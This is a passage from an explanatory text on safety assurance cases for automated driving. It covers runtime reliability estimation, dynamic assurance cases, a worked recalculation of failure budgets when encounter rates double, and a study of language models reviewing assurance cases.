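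Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose estimating how rain, fog and light affect a car's object detector while the car is driving. Their parking system would feed measurements of these conditions into a Bayesian network, which estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car could slow down or stop when the estimated likelihood gets too low. The estimate depends on the measurements, so a fog sensor that fails in fog would make it too high.

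### Dynamic assurance cases

A dynamic assurance case connects its argument to data from operation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Engineers attach a monitor to each claim that depends on an assumption about operation. When a monitor detects a violation, software marks the claim as reopened and adds the log. After a software update, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and use the estimated cost of new evidence to plan what to repeat first.

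So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design stage, for an inspection robot in a nuclear storage facility. When results from one of their two verification tools change, a plugin rewrites the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand.

Reopening a claim automatically is useful, but closing one automatically is riskier because updated numbers can meet the requirements of an argument that is no longer valid. For example, if cars start meeting a new kind of trailer, a plugin could update the encounter rate while the test-track evidence still covers only the old kinds. Some monitors in this framework would also reopen a claim when a confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, which again raises the dispute over what such a score means.

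### When encounters are twice as frequent

Suppose the fleet records 40 partly blocked lanes in its first 1,000 hours of driving, when the case predicted 20. If the prediction were right, the probability of recording at least 40 would be less than 1 in 10,000. A fleet of 100,000 cars accumulates 1,000 hours of driving within half an hour on average, so the manufacturer could learn of the error on the first day, provided that the cars report encounters they handled correctly.

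The budget stays at 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, so the allowed failure probability halves to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The limits further down change by different factors:

| Part of the case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Failures allowed per encounter | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share for voter, brakes, lane estimate and speed | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share for perception | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
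| Misses allowed per channel | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Track runs without a miss for 95% confidence | 13,000 | 27,000 |

Perception's share falls by more than half because the other parts' shares stay the same. If those shares could be halved too, each channel would be allowed to miss 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ of vehicles, and about 21,000 runs would be enough.

Better sensors take months, so the manufacturer must decide what to do in the meantime. If the car only just meets the old limit, this scenario now causes 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The total for all scenarios rises to 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20% over the target but still below the illustrative human rate of 10⁻⁸. Taking 10⁻⁹ from the reserve would bring the budgets back within the target, but would leave nothing for hazards that nobody has found yet.

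Switching the system off on certain roads may be the better choice. If half the encounters happen in 5% of the driving time, for example near a few busy junctions, switching it off there lowers the rate to 0.021 per hour. The limit is then 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, close to the original. The engineers also have to find out why the estimate was wrong. If the extra vehicles stop at sharper angles than those on the test track, the measured miss probabilities no longer apply, and correcting the encounter rate alone would leave the case wrong.

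### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models can review assurance cases. They gave four models published cases for two automotive systems, a medical infusion pump and messaging software, and asked the models to give ratings and suggest improvements under each of the four review stages.

 The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With three styles of prompt and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

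The models' average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely incorrect), but the models agreed little on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so a rating depended more on the choice of model than on the quality of the case.

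The written comments were more useful than the ratings, especially when the prompt gave step-by-step review instructions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, found that the infusion pump's case had no evidence for the claim that the pump prevents overinfusion. But all the models sometimes produced false information, such as references to parts of the argument that did not exist, and they missed some duplicate labels despite instructions in the prompt to list them. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

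All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The study had no list of the real faults in each case, so it could not measure how many the models missed. One person rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, but a review can score well on all three and still omit the most dangerous fault.

Other researchers use language models to suggest defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how to judge the quality of those suggestions automatically. A more direct test of any reviewer, human or machine, would be to plant known faults in a sound case and count how many the reviewer finds. These could include faults covered by the checks at the start of this section, such as a limit per encounter that becomes a limit per hour. The misprinted miss probabilities in BMW's paper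 are a real example of a fault that could be planted.
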